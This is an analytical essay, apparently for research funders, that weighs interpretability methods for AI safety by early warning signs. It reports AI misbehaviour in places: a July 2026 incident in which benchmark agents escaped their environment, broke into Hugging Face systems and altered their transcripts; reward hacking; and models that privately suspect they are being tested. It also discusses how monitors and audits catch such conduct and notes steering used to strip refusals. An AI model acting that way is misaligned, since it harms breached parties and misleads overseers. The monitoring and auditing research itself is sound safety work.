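They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using the SAEs that Google DeepMind had released. One latent detected words that start with S fairly well but did not respond to "short". A second latent, which seemed to represent only the word "short", was active instead. Its direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active. Switching off the second latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, but made little difference if the researchers had first removed its "starts with S" component. This showed that the missing information had moved into the second latent.

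Absorption occurred in every SAE in the study, including hundreds that other people had trained, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. No SAE detected first letters as well as a linear probe. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that responds to 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

Even an error of 5% can matter, because the missed cases are the ones for which the SAE has a more specific latent. For example, a latent for deception could fail to activate on cases of insurance fraud because a latent for insurance fraud had absorbed those cases. An auditor who checked only the deception latent would then miss all of them.

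### Different latents from different training runs

If an SAE lists the features a model uses, training it again should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with its best counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.

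Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so a single SAE probably misses some meaningful concepts.

This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, which depends on a complete list of features. A forecaster in mid-2024 would probably have ruled this problem out. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported in May that its training runs were robust to the random seed, and early studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents reappeared. Those SAEs were smaller and used the older ReLU design, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. These findings no longer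 applied once laboratories adopted larger SAEs and the newer TopK design.

A partial reply came in June 2026, when Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents worsened the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

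The unstable latents were more than noise, because as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. For example, suppose one SAE has latents in the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another has latents in the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every latent in one has a cosine similarity of ½ or −½ with every latent in the other, so none of them count as shared. Yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

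This is reassuring for someone who uses the reconstruction as a whole, but less so for an auditor who reads latents one at a time, since the labels still depend on the training run. The result also comes from a small model and SAEs with about 16,000 latents, which one would expect to be more stable than the largest SAEs. A latent with little average effect could still matter to safety, because dangerous behaviour may be rare.

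The amount of training data also affects reproducibility. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For the ReLU design, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data.

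The study tested the effect of the amount of data, whereas Paulo and Belrose tested the effect of the random seed. Enough data would not necessarily raise the match to 100%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that matching becomes perfect with unlimited data only under several conditions, including that the best possible solution is unique. More data did not consistently reduce absorption either. For funders, this means that a team that needs only good reconstruction can save a great deal of computing power, but should not expect the individual latents to be the same.

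### Readable latents in random networks

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that seems to find rich concepts in it may be finding them in the data. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. Apart from latents for single tokens, they could make little sense of what the SAE found, so in 2024 this result counted in favour of SAEs.

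Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on larger models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts activated the latent. At the largest size, the descriptions scored about as well for the randomised copies as for the trained model.

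The likely reason is that a random network preserves some of the structure in text. Even in an untrained network, the word "span" produces similar activations wherever it occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. The description "active on the word *span*" is then easy to write and verify. A control experiment replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, which destroyed this consistency, and the scores fell to near chance.

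Heap and colleagues also provide the best evidence against the alarming reading of their result. They measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random copies, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The scores of trained and random models also differed more in the smaller models, which fits the 2023 result. So SAEs did find something that the models had learned, but the standard score could not distinguish it from a list of common words.

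Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on automatic readability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

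These figures are less damaging to SAEs than they look, because most of the closest matches came from the version in which directions could move. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one, so that version could still learn a good deal. When the directions were fixed, explained variance for one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and scores for editing facts also dropped clearly. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

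### Probes and steering vectors had defects too

Both of the successful methods had technical defects, so such defects were not a decisive sign. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word a random label and found that some popular probes could learn these labels too. A probe's high score therefore did not prove that the model had represented the property being tested. In *Analyzing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (July 2024), Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that the effect of a steering vector varied greatly from one input to another. For some behaviours, it often pushed the model the wrong way.

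These defects did less harm because they affected claims that the eventual users didn't need. A company that screens conversations for weapons requests needs to know whether the probe catches them, which it can measure with labelled examples. It doesn't matter much whether the model itself uses the information. Anthropic could likewise check how its steering vectors affected the tests it was running without knowing what effect they would have elsewhere.

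SAEs were supposed to provide a complete, readable list of what a model represents. Absorption makes entries on the list unreliable, and different training runs produce different lists. These defects matter much less when Anthropic uses latents only to suggest what to investigate, because the investigators check each suggestion in other ways. A forecaster should ask whether a defect damages the intended use, and give little weight to the number of defects.

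This sign also came late, which limited how useful it could have been. Anthropic discussed sensitivity in July 2024, Chanin and colleagues described absorption in September, and the worrying results on random seeds and random weights came in January 2025. By then researchers had begun to publish comparisons with simpler methods, which gave funders more direct evidence.

### Demonstrations, outside users and attention

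The famous demonstrations of SAEs, most clearly Golden Gate Claude, used tasks that the researchers had chosen themselves. Steering vectors began in much the same way. An early demonstration in 2023 made GPT-2 talk about weddings, which had no practical use. Almost every new method starts with an example that suits it, so this sign couldn't have separated the three methods. It might carry more information later, if a method's supporters still have nothing else to show after a year or two.

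Outside use of a method was an informative sign because people who didn't invent the method have less reason to flatter it. Researchers in many areas had used linear probes for years before AI companies used them as monitors. Steering gained outside users in 2024, when people began using it to remove refusals from open models. SAEs also had many outside users by late 2024, because DeepMind had released a large free collection, but most were interpretability researchers who were studying SAEs or using them to study models. Outside use is better evidence when people are using the tool to get something else done than when the tool is what they study.

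This sign favoured probes and steering vectors, but it was still weak in early 2024. SAEs for large models were so new that few outsiders could have adopted them, so their lack of users was little evidence against them.

SAEs attracted more attention and money than linear probes did but produced less that safety teams could use. Popular methods can still succeed. Researchers crowd into an area because they see promise in it, and the methods behind today's language models also attracted large sums before they had fully proved themselves. But heavy attention does indicate that the next researcher may add more elsewhere, even if the method works.

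| Sign | First visible for SAEs | Linear probes | Steering vectors | Did it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with baselines | Autumn 2023 | Absent | Absent by December 2023 | Yes |
| Cheap rival nobody had tried | Autumn 2023 | Mostly absent | Absent by December 2023 | Yes, but overlaps with the sign above |
| Progress measure not tied to a goal | October 2023 | Absent | Absent | Yes |
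| Demonstrations chosen by the authors | May 2024 | Sometimes present | Present | No |
| Defects on the method's own terms | July 2024 | Present from 2019 | Present from July 2024 | Only if the defect damages the intended use |
| Few users with a purpose of their own | Mid-2024 | Absent | Absent by late 2024 | Partly, and late |
| Heavy attention or money | May 2024 | Absent | Absent | Yes, but says little about whether a method works |

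### Saliency maps and fact localisation

Two older methods provide a small test of whether these signs are informative beyond SAEs. Saliency maps became popular after 2013, and people often judged them by whether the highlighted parts of an image looked sensible, a measure of progress that wasn't tied to any goal.

Five years later, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several versions of the technique by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checking whether the maps changed. Maps from some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. Two other methods, including the plain gradient, passed the test. Nobody had tried the edge detector as a simple baseline before, and the test would have been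 just as easy to run in the first year.

Saliency maps also show that the number of outside users can be a misleading sign. Researchers in medical imaging, among others, used the maps in their own work to illustrate which parts of an image influenced their classifiers. But a map that highlights the outline of a lung looks plausible whether or not it reflects how the classifier reached its output. Outside use is better evidence when the users would notice if the tool failed. For example, someone who uses a tool to stop a model from refusing requests can see immediately whether it worked.

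Fact localisation is a more complicated case. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model lost the answer, then restored its original activations in one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers brought the answer back, which suggested that these layers stored the fact. The team then built a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one such layer, and it did well in comparisons with fine-tuning and other editing methods.

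None of the warning signs about comparisons or measures was present, and the editing method did work, but the explanation behind it held up poorly. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues checked whether facts were easier to edit in the layers where this test had located them, and found almost no relationship. Editing a different layer, the simple alternative in this case, could work just as well.

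The early signs correctly suggested that the tool would be competitive, but they didn't indicate that its explanation was wrong. The result could have satisfied a funder who wanted a tool, but a funder who wanted to learn where models store facts should have asked for a different test.

### Turning a sign into a probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of new interpretability methods succeed. A certain sign appears in 80% of failures and 40% of successes. Out of 100 methods, 30 succeed and 12 of these show the sign. The other 70 fail and 56 of these show it. In total 68 methods show the sign, and 12 of them succeed, or about 18%. In general, if p is the probability of success before seeing the sign, and the sign appears in a share a of successes and b of failures, the new probability is

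pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A fairly strong warning sign therefore lowers the forecast from 30% to 18%, which may still be high enough to justify a modest grant. In this example, the sign's absence is more informative. It raises the forecast to 56%, because 18 of the 32 methods without the sign succeed. A sign that appears in 90% of both successful and unsuccessful methods, as author-chosen demonstrations might, leaves the forecast at 30%.

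Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. Treating all seven signs as independent and equally strong would lower the probability to about 0.3%. But a missing comparison and an untried rival nearly always occur together. Suppose that, among methods with no comparisons, 95% of the failures and 90% of the successes also have an untried rival. Learning about the rival then lowers the forecast only from 18% to 17%.

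The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what percentage of successes and failures show each sign, and five methods are far too few to estimate it. For example, SAEs and saliency maps, which count as failures for this purpose, both had a progress measure tied to no goal. Probes, steering vectors and fact localisation did not, and all three are successes if we count fact localisation as one because its editing method worked. A cautious way to estimate rates from such small numbers is to add two imaginary methods to each group, one with the sign and one without it. The rates are then 75% for failures and 20% for successes, so the sign would lower a 30% forecast of success to 10%.

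Even this is too generous, because the list of signs comes from people who already knew what had happened to SAEs. A forecaster in early 2024 could have drawn up another list, on which SAEs did well. Two groups had independently found the same result, the control with random weights had come out well, and the training loss improved predictably with more computing power. Those signs correctly suggested that SAEs would find readable directions in larger models, but they had little bearing on whether anything simpler would work better.

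The verdict on SAEs could also change. Anthropic still uses them to investigate transcripts, and Gerasimov and colleagues have built more stable SAEs by pooling the latents that recur across runs, with no apparent loss in reconstruction. If SAEs are later judged a success, the same calculation gives the sign a rate of 67% among failures and 33% among successes. The sign would then lower a 30% forecast to 18% instead of 10%.

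## How do the methods now competing for support score on the same signs?

Four methods now compete for the attention and money that SAEs attracted in 2024: reading individual neurons, translating activations into English, monitoring activations for reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and splitting a model's weights into simpler parts. A funder can check each method for the signs that SAEs showed early on, such as missing comparisons and measures of progress not tied to any goal. Most of the evidence is less than a year old, so some of these signs are less informative now than they will be in 2028.

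### Reading neurons directly

The case for SAEs began with neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence and that superposition was the wrong explanation for it.

Cammarata's clearest experiment used InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model that had supplied some of the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After he retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea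 that networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have done so most.

The estimate that drew most attention concerns language models. In many recent ones, a neuron reads the activation vector x in two ways and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the model's activations. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the left-hand factor, SiLU(g · x), acts as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, a is about −5.7, and the neuron moves the activations in the direction opposite to w. The same neuron can therefore have opposite effects depending on the sign of a. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

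In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two projects, so we can't tell from the two figures which change mattered.

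The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict rater could call those separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures grew from an original meaning. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He watched this happen during training, which makes the explanation credible for this neuron. With only a finished model to examine, though, a clever rater can invent a link between almost any two inputs. A fair test would have raters also judge random directions, without knowing which were random.

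### The pruning result and its critics

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. When, for each token, the team kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, loss rose by only 2.9%.

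The team also had AI agents describe each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were predictive. A judge model that saw only the description could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a vague description such as "ships" separates a passage about the Titanic from a random one. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired.

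An outside group soon tested whether the pruning result held for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even the model that Goodfire had tested kept about 18% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%, once the group counted an always-on expert that Goodfire had left untouched.

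Each neuron may still be readable, but having 286,000 of them on a single token limits how useful that would be. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so this is more than 4,000 neurons per layer, and Anthropic's investigators already found 100 SAE latents per token unwieldy. The comparison slightly favors SAEs, since an SAE covers only one layer and usually loses more of the model's performance, but an auditor would still need software to decide which neurons to look at.

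testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different objection. Safety researchers want explanations that hold in situations nobody has seen, so a neuron's apparent meaning may depend on the texts that researchers use to study it. The post listed harder material to try: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks. It also proposed a simple baseline, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

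Established researchers were divided about the essay. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a person can know what every part of a machine responds to without knowing how the parts produce its behaviour.

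### What clean neurons would mean for SAEs

If Cammarata is right, SAEs solve a problem that models mostly don't have. Researchers could study neurons directly, without training an SAE or losing information in its reconstruction. Two teams studying the same model would also see the same neurons, whereas SAE latents differ between training runs. That inconsistency is one of the defects that most damaged the hope of a complete list of features.

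But SAEs would still have uses. The neurons in these studies belong to only one kind of component, and a concept may reach the model's activations through many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports Cammarata. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. An SAE trained on a layer's activations could still be a convenient summary of those neurons' combined contributions. SAEs' successes at suggesting hypotheses would also stand, because they didn't depend on why neurons are hard to read.

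Neurons also need to be compared with the simple methods that beat SAEs. In Shone and Dunlap's work, neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but better than keyword and similarity search. A funder who accepted all of Cammarata's argument would have a reason to move money from SAE research to neuron research, but no new reason to expect neurons to outperform a probe when labels are available.

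Neurons might do better at audits, where nobody has labels. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had planted. The forecast for neurons would change most if this comparison found behaviours that an agent asking varied questions had missed. It would count heavily against neurons if neuron descriptions written from ordinary text failed on jailbreaks and strange tokens.

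### Putting activations into words

Someone still has to work out what a neuron or a latent means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as a reason for the newer method, which directly produces a written description of an activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the two halves of a natural language autoencoder from copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to produce h again. Training reduces the average of

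‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's answer. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, each earns a higher reward the smaller the error it leads to, and training makes the better ones more likely.

This formula does not require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalisers drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The team therefore first trains both halves on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries, the descriptions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. To check for a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them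 into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the words' meaning.

The strongest evidence that the descriptions are useful comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious cue. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They confirmed this without relying on the descriptions, by searching the data and finding such examples.

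The team also used the method to look for unspoken awareness of tests. It generated descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses and counted a response if any description stated that the model thought it was being evaluated. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the paper, gives rates of 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and under 1% on real traffic from consenting users. The measured rate fell when the team made the prompts more realistic or steered the model away from awareness of tests, as expected if the descriptions reflect what the model represents.

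The most direct comparison with other methods used the original auditing game. An AI agent succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd habits exploited known biases in reward models and that the model knew this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. An SAE trained on similarly general data did not reliably help. It revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

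The result is less decisive than it sounds because the team placed its tool at a layer where earlier research had already found the connecting idea. Versions trained at a later layer did not reveal it, and a real auditor would not know which layer to choose. The team had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, though two members checked the new rules against their own judgements before the main runs. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, they found those documents almost immediately with an ordinary search for "reward model", and the autoencoder added nothing.

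### When a description is invented

The main objection to natural language autoencoders is that a fluent description may be false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not mention. The training formula helps explain this error, because the title correctly links the activation to Korean history and so improves the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente's team found that deleting false but relevant claims made reconstructions worse than deleting irrelevant ones did. False claims remained common throughout training.

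The team's remedy is to trust broad themes more than details, and to trust claims that recur at several neighbouring points in a text. Both rules came from claims about the text that anyone can check by reading it, which isn't possible for a claim such as "the model suspects a trap". The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could recognise from an activation that the text is about blackmail and then guess what an AI in that situation would be thinking. The team acknowledges that the verbaliser could describe structure that isn't there.

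A simpler method is to ask the model whether the conversation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. These are sensible reasons to expect their method to do better, but a comparison on models with known secrets would be more convincing.

To test whether a tool detects a model's beliefs or only produces plausible guesses, researchers could train two models to behave identically on a set of prompts, one because of a planted belief and the other for a harmless reason, and run the tool on both. If the tool's descriptions mentioned the belief only for the model that had it, the forecast for the method should rise a great deal. If the descriptions were equally suspicious for both models, auditors would have to treat the method only as a source of ideas.

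The method also takes too much compute for anything but close investigation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Training the method for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the initial stage on summaries. A company that wants to monitor everything its models do needs a much faster method.

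### Monitoring reasoning that a model does not write down

Much of the safety work at AI companies relies on reading what a model writes before it acts. Activation monitors are meant for cases where the model plans something without writing it down. Lindsey made this one of his team's priorities because newer models can do more of their reasoning unwritten.

Companies already know how to run a linear probe on every token, but they have difficulty finding labels for thoughts that nobody can see. One solution is to label actions. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, along with probes that detect it in real time. Reward hacking suits this approach because a computer can often check whether a model solved a problem or tampered with the test. Plans that the model hasn't yet carried out are harder to label.

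The Jacobian lens reveals concepts that a model is poised to mention but may not have written, and it needs no labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average these tables over many points in ordinary text to get one fixed map for each layer. Applying the map to an activation shows which words that activation is pushing the model towards.

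Averaging can also produce the wrong sign. If three points in the text give a value of 1 for an entry in the table and a fourth, very noisy point gives −9, the average is −1.5. In October 2026, Anthropic described a correction that groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and learns which groups to ignore. It also incorporated an improvement that other researchers had posted online, so people outside the original team were building on the lens within three months, though they were interpretability researchers and not safety teams with a problem of their own. The lens also has a built-in limit, since it won't clearly show a thought that doesn't correspond to a word.

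Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its audits, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for various internal states. A score of 6 or more means that the tools connected the state to a particular choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the company gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model would have refused a harmful request anyway, suspecting a test makes no difference. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 came closer to answering this, because the team suppressed the awareness and measured how the model then behaved.

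An incident in July 2026 shows how far this kind of monitoring is from routine use. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators could not query the main model and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter the transcripts, and METR judged that they had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

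Henry sees this as an argument for reading activations, which an agent can't edit as easily as a text file. But the simpler alternative, monitoring written reasoning, would probably have worked this time. OpenAI also reported that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if the company had switched it on.

A company should probably measure how many harmful actions an activation monitor catches that a good text monitor misses, with the total number of false alarms held constant. An activation monitor that catches 95% of bad behaviour adds nothing if the text monitor catches the same 95%. Evidence that activation monitors catch a substantial part of what text monitors miss would change the forecast more than any improvement in the probes' own accuracy.

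### Decomposing a model's weights

Some researchers want to take apart a model's weights, because they contain everything the model could do, including any behaviour whose trigger nobody has tried. Activations show only what the model does with the inputs it is given. Goodfire has published the main recent papers, by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, in June 2025 and May 2026.

A weight matrix W is a table of numbers that turns one list of activations into another. The method writes it as a sum of simple parts:

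W = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part reads one direction vᵢ in the input and writes one direction uᵢ in the output. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) equals twice a part that reads and writes (1, 1), plus a part that reads and writes (1, −1). Given the input (1, 1), the matrix returns (4, 4). The part for (1, −1) contributes nothing to that output, so deleting it would not change the result.

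The same matrix also splits in other ways. One part could read only the first input number and write (3, 1), while another reads only the second and writes (1, 3). These add up to the same matrix, but the input (1, 1) now needs both. Training looks for a split in which as few parts as possible matter on each input. To check that the other parts don't matter, the 2025 version of the method weakens them by random amounts and measures whether the model's output changes.

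This is a stricter test than an SAE has to pass, because the parts have to add up to the model's weights and the model has to keep working without the parts judged not to matter. The method still doesn't fully deliver the promised advantage, because it decides which parts matter by running the model on data and so may handle a mechanism badly if nothing in the data activates it.

A single part is usually too small to be a mechanism, so researchers group parts together. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared two ways of doing this on small networks whose mechanisms were already known. Before testing them, he predicted that grouping parts by how they affect the output would work better than grouping parts that tend to matter on the same inputs, but he was wrong. It is a good sign that researchers in this area make predictions that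 can fail, but the result also shows that the list of mechanisms depends on how the researcher chooses to group parts.

Mayner's language model has 67 million parameters, about a five-hundredth the size of the model in Goodfire's pruning study. SAEs were at about this stage in September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues applied them to Pythia-70M. Eight months later, SAEs worked on a commercial model. Weight decomposition may scale more slowly, because it has to explain whole calculations and not just one layer's activations. There seems to be no published comparison of weight decomposition with other methods on a safety task, but that is weak evidence against it, as it was for SAEs when they were tested on models this small.

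The result to wait for would come from a test in which researchers plant a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, leave the phrase out of the data they use for the decomposition, and check whether the parts reveal the behaviour. Success would show that the method can find a danger that never appears in the activations an auditor collects. Comparing the model's neurons before and after fine-tuning takes less work and attempts the same thing, so any such experiment should include it for comparison.

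### The signs compared

The table covers each method's use in safety work. Where a cell names a rival, researchers have not yet tested it thoroughly against the method.

| Sign | Neurons | Natural language autoencoders | Monitoring unwritten reasoning | Weight decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with baselines | Absent; compared with classifiers and steering methods | Mostly absent, but relies on one auditing game | Partly present; few tests against text monitors | Present |
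| Cheap rival nobody had tried | Predicting behaviour from the prompt alone | Asking the model directly | A text monitor allowed the same false alarms | Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning |
| Progress measure not tied to a goal | Present; share of readable neurons | Partly present; variance explained | Absent; harmful actions caught | Present; few parts needed per input |
| Demonstrations chosen by the authors | Present | Present, though some came from real audits | Present | Present |
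| Defects that damage the intended use | Too many active neurons to read | Invented claims | Scarce labels | Groups depend on the method used |
| Few users with a purpose of their own | Present | Partly present; Anthropic's auditors use it | Partly present; Anthropic's auditors use it | Present |
| Heavy attention or money | Present since October 2026 | Moderate | Growing | Absent |

Monitoring unwritten reasoning shows the fewest warning signs, largely because it can be judged by the same measure of success as the probes that companies already use. Neurons are the closest match to SAEs in 2024, with a striking public claim, a measure of readability and a great deal of attention. One important difference is that Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods within seven weeks of the essay.

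### Questions for 2027 and 2028

Answering each of the following questions would settle something a funder needs to know. A question is void if nobody runs a qualifying experiment by the deadline, and forecasters should estimate separately how likely that is. Two researchers with no stake in the method decide whether an experiment qualifies, and a third breaks ties.

*Will a study published by 31 December 2027 find that at least 80% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job?* Raters label 500 randomly chosen poles, using passages from the strongest 3% of each pole's activations. Half the passages come from ordinary web text and half from the harder kinds that testingthewaters listed. The raters also label 500 random directions, without knowing which are which. For a yes, the share with one main job must be at least 30 percentage points lower among the random directions than among the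 poles. inneratom-ai's announced labelling study of Cammarata's claim could answer the question if it follows these rules.

*Will an experiment published by 31 December 2027 show that a natural language autoencoder helps an AI agent find planted behaviours more often than the best tool that uses only a model's text?* The agent investigates all 56 models in AuditBench with each tool, using the same computing budget, which includes the compute used to train the autoencoder. The researchers choose the layer before the audits begin and train the autoencoder only on general data. The agent gets one guess instead of ten, so following an invented claim can make it fail. The answer is YES only if the agent's success rate is at least ten percentage points higher with the autoencoder. If the agent succeeds more than 85% of the time with the text-only tool, the test has become too easy and the question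 is void.

*Will a test published by 31 December 2028 show that activation monitoring catches at least a quarter of the harmful actions that a text monitor misses?* The test must use at least 200 harmful actions by a commercial model released in 2027 or later. Investigators must have confirmed these actions from computer logs, not from either monitor. The text monitor must be the developer's best, and it may flag 1% of ordinary transcripts. The two monitors together may flag no more than that. For example, if the text monitor catches 120 of 200 actions, the two together must catch at least 140.

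## How should a funder divide money between methods, and when should it stop?

The experiments that would answer those questions may not produce results until 2027 or 2028, and funders have to allocate money before then. They can't know which method will succeed, but they can find out what others already fund and which methods would probably fail together. They can also fund research in stages, so that a wrong choice wastes less money.

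### Who pays for interpretability?

AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for much of the best-known interpretability research. Their researchers can examine unreleased models and use a method soon after it works. No outside funder can influence a commercial model as quickly. But a company has little reason to pay for research on a competitor's models, or for a public test in which its own tools might do badly.

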